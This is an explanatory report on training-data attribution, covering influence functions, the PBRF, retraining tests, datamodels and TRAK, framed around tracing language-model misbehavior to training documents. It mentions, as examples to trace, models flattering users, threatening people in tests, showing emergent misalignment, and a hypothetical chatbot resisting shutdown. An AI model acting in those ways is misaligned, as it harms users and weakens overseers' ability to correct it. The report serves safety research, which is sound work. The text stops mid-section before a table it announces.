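# Training-data attribution: tracing a model's misbehavior to its training data without retraining

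## What training-data attribution estimates

Training-data attribution scores a machine-learning model's training examples by their estimated contribution to something the model does. Researchers use it to debug models, choose better training data and study how models generalize. Safety researchers are especially interested in misbehavior. When a language model flatters its users, gives out dangerous instructions or threatens someone in a test, its developers want to know which training documents are responsible, so that they could delete or rewrite those documents before training again.

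*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames attribution as a counterfactual question about how a model's prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular training example. The obvious way to find out is to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models. Repeating this for each example is called leave-one-out retraining, and it is the textbook reference for influence. It needs one training run per example, which *Concept Influence* (2026), by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, says takes too much compute to be practical even for small models.

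The compute needed for retraining depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Some developers follow this with mid-training on a smaller, more selective mix. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts and responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this order for OLMo 2, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

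The 32-billion-parameter model in the institute's later Olmo 3 family took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million. For the family's 7-billion-parameter model, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists 234,475 GPU-hours of pretraining, 2,409 of SFT on reasoning examples and 286 of DPO. A laboratory can therefore repeat the late stages a few times, which is why many retraining experiments concern fine-tuning data. But rerunning that DPO stage once for each of 1,000 suspect pairs would take 286,000 GPU-hours, more than the pretraining took. A single complete run at the frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI estimates charted up to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

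### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions into machine learning from robust statistics, where they date from the 1970s. An influence function gives a first-order estimate of how a model's behavior would change if one training example's weight changed slightly. Computing it requires only the existing model, with no retraining.

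In the derivation, θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z; for a language model it is usually the negative log-probability of the text. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how that loss curves around the trained parameters. The query is the prompt and response, or set of them, that one wants to trace to training data, and f(θ) is the quantity measured on it. For example, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions. Their query was a set of 300 such questions with declining answers, and their f was the average log-probability of those answers.

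The first step is to give one example z a little extra weight ε in the training objective. The trained parameters then become a function of ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, this is the model as trained on its N examples. Setting ε = 1/N adds a second copy of z, and setting ε = −1/N removes the existing copy.

Next, differentiate the optimum. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes, because θ(ε) is by definition the minimum for each ε. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

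H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This says how the parameters would move. The chain rule carries the movement over to the measured behavior:

influence of z on f = ∇f(θ)ᵀ · dθ/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying by ε turns this rate into a predicted change, so the estimate for removing z is −1/N times its influence.

The gradient on z is the direction in which z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian enlarges that push along directions where moving the parameters barely raises the loss on the rest of the data, and shrinks it along directions where the loss rises sharply. The gradient of f then picks out the part of the movement that affects the query. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that computing ∇fᵀH⁻¹ once per query saves work, because each training example then requires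 only a gradient and a dot product. The Hessian of a large model is too big to invert exactly, so researchers use a compact approximation such as EK-FAC.

Papers differ on the sign of an influence score. In this report, a positive influence means that more weight on the training example would raise f, the measured behavior, and that removing the example should lower it. Luo and colleagues follow the same convention. Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as their f, so a positive score in their paper marks a training example that makes the model worse on that test example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also measures the loss but drops the minus sign, so a high score again means that the training example made the response more likely.

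The derivation assumes that training found a unique minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction around it. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks, where the formula comes closer to a more local quantity called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the trained parameters change when one example gets extra weight while a penalty keeps the model close to its current outputs and parameters.

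### A worked example with four numbers

Part of the gap between the formula and retraining arises even in a one-parameter model that isn't a neural network. In this example, the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each example x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The optimum is the mean, 3. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H = 1.

The gradient on the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is +3. Removing it means ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that the optimum will move by −0.75. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, a move of −1. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size because it assumes the curvature stays at 1. Without the 6, the curvature falls to 3/4, since the other three examples each still have a weight of 1/4. The optimum therefore moves by −0.75 / 0.75 = −1.

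| Removed | Move the formula predicts | Move after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The last row matters most for anyone filtering a dataset. Removing 3 alone changes nothing and removing 6 alone moves the optimum by −1, but removing both moves it by −1.5. The joint effect therefore differs from the sum of the individual effects, even when each is measured exactly by retraining. Yet people usually choose a group by adding up individual scores. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes this shortcut, in which the search for the set of a given size with the largest joint effect simply selects the examples with the largest individual effects. For a mean, the formula underestimates the change by a fraction equal to the share of the data removed. That error is negligible for one document in a million, but it reaches 10 percent when a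 tenth of the dataset is removed. The error for large networks follows no such simple rule.

In the same example, suppose the query is the number 5 and f is minus the model's loss on it. At θ = 3 the gradient of f is 2, so by the chain rule the influence on f is 2 × 3 = 6 for the training example 6 and 2 × (−2) = −4 for the training example 1. More weight on 6 would therefore improve the model's prediction of 5, and more weight on 1 would worsen it. The formula predicts that removing 6 changes f by −1.5, while the actual change after retraining is −2.5.

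### Four claims about a document and a behavior

Someone who reports that a document "caused" a behavior could mean any of these:

- *Resemblance*: the document looks like the behavior.
- *Reweighting*: slightly more weight on the document would raise the behavior slightly.
- *Removal*: training without the document would reduce the behavior.
- *Sufficiency*: training on the document alone, or on a small set of such documents, would produce the behavior.

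An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if a training document were given slightly more or less weight. People mostly want to know how the behavior would change if the document were removed. They often check a result by reading the top-ranked documents, but this only shows whether those documents resemble the behavior.

In the four-number example, some of these claims are true of a training example while others are false. Suppose the behavior is the model's output of 3. The training example 3 matches it exactly, and a model trained on that example alone would also output 3. But the example's influence on the output is zero, and removing it doesn't change the output. The example 6 is the least similar to the output, but it has the highest influence, and removing it lowers the output the most.

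Several rival methods score training examples directly by resemblance. An LLM judge is a language model that reads each example and scores it against a written description of the behavior. A probe is a direction in a model's internal activations that represents the behavior, and each example is scored by how far its activations lie along that direction. Text similarity ranks examples by the words they share with the query, and the standard version, BM25, gives rare words more weight. None of these methods estimates how changing the data would affect the model, but a ranking by resemblance could still identify the right documents to remove.

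Koh and Liang showed early on that a training example's influence on a prediction doesn't always match its resemblance to the test example. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognize a particular 7. These images were correctly labeled but very different from the test image by the model's measure, and a plain similarity score wrongly counted them as helpful.

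Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the same divergence in language models. They removed from a training corpus every sentence their filters could find with a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact, and trained small GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences. When only the model trained on the full corpus learned the property, they tested whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. Influence functions mostly failed this test for facts. On a Wikipedia corpus, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences per query mentioned both halves of the fact (such as Paris and France), while 66 percent mentioned just one. For reflexive pronouns, the expected sentences made up 30 percent of the top ten results from the best influence method and 100 percent of those from BM25.

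The other 70 percent are not necessarily errors. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could well help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern being tested hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Other high scores look like artifacts. In the test on facts, 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a city and a date. The researchers explain this by a scaling step that inflates the weight of a single name in a very short text. Reading the top-ranked documents does not reliably show whether a high score reflects real influence or an artifact.

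The effects of reweighting and removing examples can also differ, although the formula treats removal as a larger reweighting. Luo and colleagues ranked the SFT data of four open-weight models by influence on declining to answer, took the 2.5 percent at each end of the ranking, and retrained with those examples either deleted or counted double. The effects were unstable from model to model and sometimes ran opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples so that they declined to answer did raise the behavior consistently, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The scores are therefore useful for finding examples where changing the content has a large effect. But this doesn't show that they predict the effect of reweighting or removing examples, since a rewritten example pushes the model in a new direction.

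Sufficiency is the easiest of the four to mistake for removal. *Concept Influence* reports that models fine-tuned on a full dataset of insecure computer code scored roughly 1 percent on a measure of how "evil" they were, while models fine-tuned on only the most influential 10 to 20 percent of the dataset scored around 10 percent. The selected examples can evidently produce the behavior, but it might persist without them, because the remaining 80 to 90 percent may contain plenty of examples that teach the same thing less efficiently. When many examples teach the same behavior, it is easy to show that many different subsets are sufficient, but removing any one of those subsets may do very little.

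### The retraining test

Supporting a removal claim requires a retraining test, which means changing the training data as the scores suggest, training again from the same starting point with the same settings, and measuring the behavior. With SFT data, the change is usually to delete the top-ranked examples. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* tests deletion on DPO data too, but also tries swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the top-ranked pairs before redoing DPO from the SFT model.

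A drop in the behavior after such a change proves little by itself, because deleting *any* large set of examples can cause one. In the July 2026 post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. The model showed emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior after training on narrowly harmful data, in 18.72 percent of its answers. Deleting the 6,000 examples that influence functions ranked highest reduced the rate by about a third, to 12.15 percent, but deleting 6,000 examples at random also reduced it, to 13.94 percent. The random deletion left the mixture about half harmful, so the model presumably misbehaved less because it had trained on half as much data.

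The random-removal baseline repeats the test with an equal number of examples removed at random. Random removal accounts for 4.8 of the 6.6 points that the influence ranking seemed to gain. The remaining 1.8 points may be noise, because the sampling error on the difference between two rates is about 1.7 points, assuming the 800 answers behind each rate are independent. Luo and colleagues' protocol checks whether each intervention moved the behavior in the predicted direction and whether it did so by more than matched random sets did. The second check is needed because a method can pass the first without providing any information about which examples to pick.

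Training itself is a second source of randomness. Most training runs start with some random values (in LoRA, those in the added matrices) and process the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same data with another seed gives a different model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution, and the effect of removing an example as a shift in that distribution. Comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it uses only a single draw from each distribution. On this view, the poor match that earlier researchers found between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining does not necessarily mean the scores are wrong. "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy," they write. One example in a large dataset shifts the distribution so slightly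 that detecting the shift takes many runs.

The number of runs needed can be calculated with ordinary statistics. Suppose a behavior rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and the deletion truly lowers the rate by 1 point. Putting that effect two standard errors from zero takes 32 runs with the examples and 32 without. An effect half as large requires four times as many runs. This favors tests that delete thousands of examples at once, although such tests can't isolate the effect of any single example. A deletion can also change the results in ways the average doesn't show. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made it vary far more from run to run.

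Holding the noise fixed is a cheaper way to deal with it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the mid-training of Olmo-3-7B on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. One of the edited versions replaced every "Okay" with "Chicken". All three runs used the same seed and data order, so neither could explain a difference between the models. Luo and colleagues also fixed the data order. This makes a comparison of two runs much more precise, but it doesn't show whether the effect would appear under another seed. Only more runs can show that, and few groups can pay for them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained and scored on a single seed because of the computing cost. Rosser and Lee's whole training set was a 25,000-example sample, and retraining still took more time and money than all the scoring.

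## Small networks: why influence estimates and retraining disagree

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the influence formula, so researchers first tested it on networks small enough to retrain many times.

### The first checks

Koh and Liang started with a model that meets the assumptions, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They picked a test digit that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn, and the actual changes in the test digit's loss closely matched the predicted changes.

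Koh and Liang next trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with only 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 steps it still hadn't converged, and its loss didn't curve upward in every direction. They therefore added a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

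This was a fairly easy test. To get the "actual" change, they removed an image and trained the finished network for another 30,000 steps, rather than training a new one from scratch. They also checked only the images with the highest scores, whose effects should be the easiest to detect.

Corners in the loss cause a separate problem. The loss of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Straight lines have no curvature, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to the corner. In Koh and Liang's experiment, the influence formula therefore greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining reached 0.95. Many neural networks contain similar corners.

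### Worse estimates in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this success carried over to other networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Like Koh and Liang, they removed an example and continued training from the finished network. They relied mainly on the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the sizes of the effects.

The smallest network classified iris flowers and had one hidden layer of five units, few enough for the researchers to compute its Hessian exactly. The correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it. Deeper networks had a more sharply curved loss, which the researchers think makes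 the formula's straight-line extrapolation less accurate.

They then tested standard image classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – | – |
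| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images. With 40 points, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so differences between neighboring rows are weak evidence. The fall from 0.87 to 0.22 on MNIST is much too large to be chance. However, weight decay does not reliably help, since VGG13 and ResNet18 did better without it on CIFAR-10.

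The correlation also depended on the choice of examples. In the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it fell sharply when the researchers checked lower-ranked training images. The order of the top-ranked examples is therefore more reliable than the order of the rest.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues found a problem with the retraining. When they trained the original network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Their leave-one-out test had also used two extra passes, so the effect of training for longer could easily have hidden the effect of removing one image.

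### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured this problem along with four others. They went from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

1. *Warm-start gap*: the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. A network can have many equally good minima, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.
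2. *Proximity gap*: the effect of damping, which is equivalent to penalizing the model for moving away from its trained parameters.
3. *Non-convergence gap*: the effect of training for longer, which retraining mixes up with the effect of removing the example.
4. *Linearization error*: the error from following a straight line when the model's true response is curved.
5. *Solver error*: the error from approximating the inverse Hessian.

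For each network, they chose 20 training examples at random. They removed one example at a time and retrained from the original starting point, with the same data order and training length as the original run. They also continued training from the finished network, first on the ordinary loss and then on a series of modified objectives, each one step closer to the influence formula. Finally, they computed the influence estimate. They measured each gap as the average distance between the outputs of two neighboring versions of the network on the training data.

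| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

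The models' outputs are on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for nearly all of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues call them gaps rather than errors because each is the difference between the answers to two different questions. Only linearization and the solver introduce errors in answering a fixed question.

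This pattern has exceptions, such as AlexNet, where the proximity gap was tiny. The transformer, the only language model in the study, had the largest share of true error. Linearization and the solver made up about 5 percent of its total, compared with 0.2 percent for the two-hidden-layer network. That share is still small, but the transformer was far smaller than any modern language model.

Bae and colleagues' results conflict with those of Basu and colleagues on two points. Basu's group reported that continuing from the trained parameters gave much the same result as retraining from scratch, but Bae's group found a large warm-start gap in most networks. Bae's group also found no strong relationship between a network's depth and the size of the gaps. Both groups agree that weight decay can help, at least in some networks.

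The small linearization errors in the table apply to removing a single example. When Bae and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 percent of the training data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew too. Anyone who uses influence scores to delete a large part of a dataset should expect both problems.

### The question that the formula answers

Influence estimates and retraining may disagree mostly because they answer different questions. Bae and colleagues formalized the question that influence estimates answer as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

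The four-number example shows why they needed it. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 6 stops early, at θ = 2 instead of 3. Continuing with all four numbers would move θ to 3, while continuing without the 6 would leave it at 2, the mean of the remaining numbers. Removing the 6 therefore makes a difference of −1, even though comparing θ before and after the removal shows no change.

The PBRF avoids this by replacing the training loss with an objective that the current parameters already minimize. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped. In this report's sign convention, the PBRF is

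θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term gives example z an extra weight ε, exactly as in the original derivation.

The last term is the damping penalty, which grows with the squared distance from the trained parameters. It prevents the parameters from drifting in directions that the data do not constrain.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. Write yˢ for the trained model's output on example i, y for its output at the new parameters, and tᵢ for the correct answer. The term is then the Bregman divergence

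Dᵢ(θ) = L(y, tᵢ) − L(yˢ, tᵢ) − ∇L(yˢ, tᵢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

This term is the change in the loss minus the change that a straight-line extrapolation from yˢ would predict. Subtracting the straight line removes the remaining slope of the loss, which would have kept changing the model if training had continued. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models), minimizing this term amounts to training the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions instead of the correct answers.

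The common loss functions are convex in the model's outputs, meaning they never curve downward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the Bregman term and the damping penalty are therefore never negative, and that both are zero at θˢ. This makes θˢ a minimum at ε = 0 by construction, wherever training stopped.

In the four-number example with λ = 0, every Dᵢ becomes ½(θ − 2)², regardless of the training number. Removing the 6 then moves θ from 2 to 2/3, a change of −1.33. The influence formula uses the gradient at θ = 2, which is 2 − 6 = −4, and predicts a change of −1. The difference between −1 and −1.33 is linearization error. Both values have the right sign, whereas removing the 6 and continuing to train gave no change.

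Differentiating the PBRF gives almost the same formula as before:

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

The Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, replaces H. It includes how the loss curves as the outputs change but leaves out how the outputs curve as the parameters change. G therefore never has negative curvature, and adding λ guarantees that the inverse exists. Grosse and colleagues later used G for large language models and checked EK-FAC against the PBRF.

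Influence estimates match the PBRF far better than they match retraining. Across five networks trained on MNIST, their Spearman correlation was between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF, but between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch. The 0.52 came from LeNet, whose Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, so a few large effects probably produced much of that agreement. Each comparison covers only 20 removed examples.

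### Whether that question is useful

Someone investigating misbehavior wants to know whether the model would have behaved differently if it had never seen certain documents, but the PBRF doesn't answer that question. A LessWrong post, *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, makes this objection, and one commenter argues that learning an example and then unlearning it, by pushing the model's loss on it back up, is not the same as never training on it.

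Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions don't need the exact effect of retraining. In one test, they gave random labels to 10 percent of their MNIST training images and ranked all the images by their influence on themselves. Checking the top 20 percent of a ranking based on the PBRF found more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, and influence functions performed similarly. The result is useful for cleaning data but is weak evidence that influence functions can trace misbehavior. Mislabeled images stand out because they conflict with the rest of the data, but a document that teaches a model to flatter its users may not conflict with it.

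In a less prominent but more relevant experiment in the same paper, Bae and colleagues continued training each finished network twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference to cancel out the effect of longer training. On four small datasets, the Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. Without the all-data run as a control, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from a missing control, and influence functions do predict something about real retraining, as long as it starts from the finished model.

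That can reveal how a model generalizes. Suppose that slightly more weight on a story about a rebellious robot would make a chatbot more likely to resist shutdown. This would show that the trained model connects the story with resisting shutdown, even if it would have resisted without ever seeing the story. Of the four claims about a document and a behavior, the PBRF supports a local version of the reweighting claim but does not settle the removal claim.

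The local view could miss a document that mattered only early in training. If the model first learned a habit from one set of documents and thousands of others later reinforced it, the early ones might show almost no influence at the end. The estimates can also predict only so far ahead. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) examines five doubtful assumptions behind influence functions and concludes that most are fixable. The exception is that models trained with and without an example drift further apart as training goes on, so the predicted influence fades.

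Leave-one-out retraining is also an imperfect standard. It is noisy and, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. Influence scores might therefore still identify a useful group to delete, despite their near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch. Testing this requires deleting groups, as the linear datamodeling score (LDS) does with random subsets.

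Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different theoretical defense. They show, without assuming that the loss is convex, that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the training steps. The LessWrong post more cautiously recommends using the scores to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behavior. Its author saw no strong evidence at the time that the scores could reliably predict the results of such changes.

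### Two methods can disagree and both be right

Bae and colleagues compared one formula with several versions of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extend the idea to attribution methods in general. They argue that "influence" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure of behavior, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that follows. The example's influence is then the expected change in that measure.

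Common methods differ in these choices, often without saying so:

| Method | Behavior measure | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Extra weight | One training step |
| Trajectory-based methods | Loss on the query | Extra weight | Sum over points in the training run |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Tiny extra weight | Re-optimizing near the trained parameters |
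| Leave-one-out | The behavior itself | Removal | Retraining |

Li and colleagues call it specification mismatch when two methods use different specifications. This is separate from approximation error, which is the difference between a method's estimate and the exact answer under a single specification.

To separate the two, they trained a regularized logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST clothing images. This model has a single minimum, so they could compute the answers to high precision and attribute any remaining disagreement to the specification. They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

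| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior measure | Loss and margin over the best wrong class | 0.747 |
| Behavior measure | Loss and raw score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

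The choice of behavior measure matters because a training example can raise the scores of all classes at once, which raises the correct class's raw score without improving the prediction. The intervention matters less here unless the extra weight is very large. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, an extra weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of one image.

In the last row, a τ of 0.043 means that the two rankings agree on only 52 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. One gradient step treats every direction in parameter space alike, while the inverse Hessian greatly enlarges movement along directions where the loss is nearly flat. The rankings agree more at the top, where they share 38 percent of their highest-ranked 5 percent of examples, compared with about 5 percent by chance. For someone who reads or deletes only the top-ranked documents, the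 two methods are more closely related than the τ suggests.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. One step and the inverse-Hessian response again gave nearly unrelated rankings, with a τ of 0.058. Removing an example and giving it extra weight now also gave nearly unrelated rankings, with values of τ close to zero. They treat this as another effect of the specification, but the non-convergence gap may be part of the explanation. With an extra weight of 0.001, the two interventions agreed on the sign of an example's influence only 5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This would happen if further training improved the predictions in both cases, because the same improvement counts as harmful influence after a removal and as helpful influence after adding weight.

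With the specification fixed, approximation error grew as expected when the training step or the extra weight increased. The exception was in the one-step test, where predictions of the raw class score stayed accurate because in a logistic regression that score changes in proportion to the parameters.

When two methods disagree, the first thing to check is whether they are meant to estimate the same quantity. If not, they could both be exactly right. Otherwise at least one is inaccurate, although the disagreement doesn't show which. Judging a method's accuracy requires a reference that measures the same quantity, so a poor match between influence functions and retraining from scratch is not by itself evidence of a calculation error.

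The choice of behavior measure still affects which attribution method works better. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 percent of the labels wrong, and ranked the training images by how much they harmed predictions on a trusted set. They scored each ranking by its average precision at finding the wrong labels, which was about 0.20 for a random ranking. When they used the loss as the behavior measure, an inverse-Hessian method scored 0.54 and TracIn, a trajectory-based method, scored 0.35. When they used the raw score of the correct class instead, the inverse-Hessian method scored 0.42 and TracIn scored 0.60.

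They also retrained after deleting the 10 percent of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the raw score, but by only 1.1 points when it used the loss. Deleting the same number of images at random lowered accuracy.

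## Methods that follow the whole training run

An influence function does not account for when a document appeared in training. Several newer methods try to predict the result of retraining. Some use many extra training runs, some use a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and others replay the entire run.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a common test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, it takes four steps:

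1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its behavior on the query.
3. Predict each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries.

Suppose a method predicts the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for five subsets, and the ranks after retraining are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 1 for four of the subsets and agree for the other, so the squared differences add up to 4. With m = 5 subsets, the correlation is

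ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

A score from only five subsets is weak evidence, because a random ordering would score 0.8 or more one time in 15. Park and colleagues estimate the LDS from 100 to 500 retrained models. The LDS depends only on ranks, so predictions ten times too large would get the same score.

Papers treat the randomness of training differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Some retrain on each subset with several seeds and average the results, while others fix the seed and data order throughout.

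### Datamodels and TRAK

The most direct way to predict retraining is to fit the scores to retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every test image they recorded each classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of training images present:

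predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the training images i in the subset

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of image i. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that few training images matter for any one prediction. The same classifiers are reused for every test image, so only the regression has to be repeated.

On new random halves, the predicted margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 models per subset. This correlation pools many test images, and some images are easier than others for every model, so it makes the predictions look more accurate than an LDS would.

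In a second experiment, closer to what an investigator would do, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen for their likely effect on a given test image, and retrained. Across all removals, the predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. They also used the datamodels to search for the smallest removal that would make retrained classifiers misclassify a test image. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough, while the best rival method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90 percent of the 300 test images tested. For these classifiers, datamodels therefore support claims about the effect of removing specific groups of examples.

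Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so training 300,000 of them takes about 1,400 GPU-hours. A large language model requires too much compute to train that many times.

TRAK replaces most of those runs with gradients. For each of a handful of trained models, it computes the gradient of the model's output on each example. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which makes the gradient much shorter while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. TRAK uses the shortened gradients as inputs to a logistic regression that stands in for the network, and averages the resulting scores over the trained models.

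A logistic regression has the advantage that a standard formula closely approximates the effect of removing an example. The formula resembles the influence function but also divides by one minus the example's share of the curvature. In the earlier case of fitting the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the 6 has a quarter of the curvature, so dividing by 0.75 turns the predicted change of −0.75 into the exact −1.

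Park and colleagues report that TRAK can match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The largest language model they applied it to had 300 million parameters.

### Following an example through training

TRAK still treats the trained network as the solution to a fixed problem. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the training steps themselves. Suppose each step uses one example and has size η. An example z used at step k pushes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θₖ). Each later step t then multiplies that push by (I − ηHₜ), where Hₜ is the curvature of the loss on the example used at step t. For a run of T steps, the effect of extra weight on z is

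dθ/dε = −Σₖ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1}) η∇L(z, θₖ)

where the sum covers every step that used z.

The four numbers show why timing matters. Training starts at θ = 0 and goes through 1, 2, 3 and 6 once, moving θ halfway toward each number in turn. Without the 6, θ ends at 2.125. The table shows how much the 6 adds to the final θ when it comes first and when it comes last.

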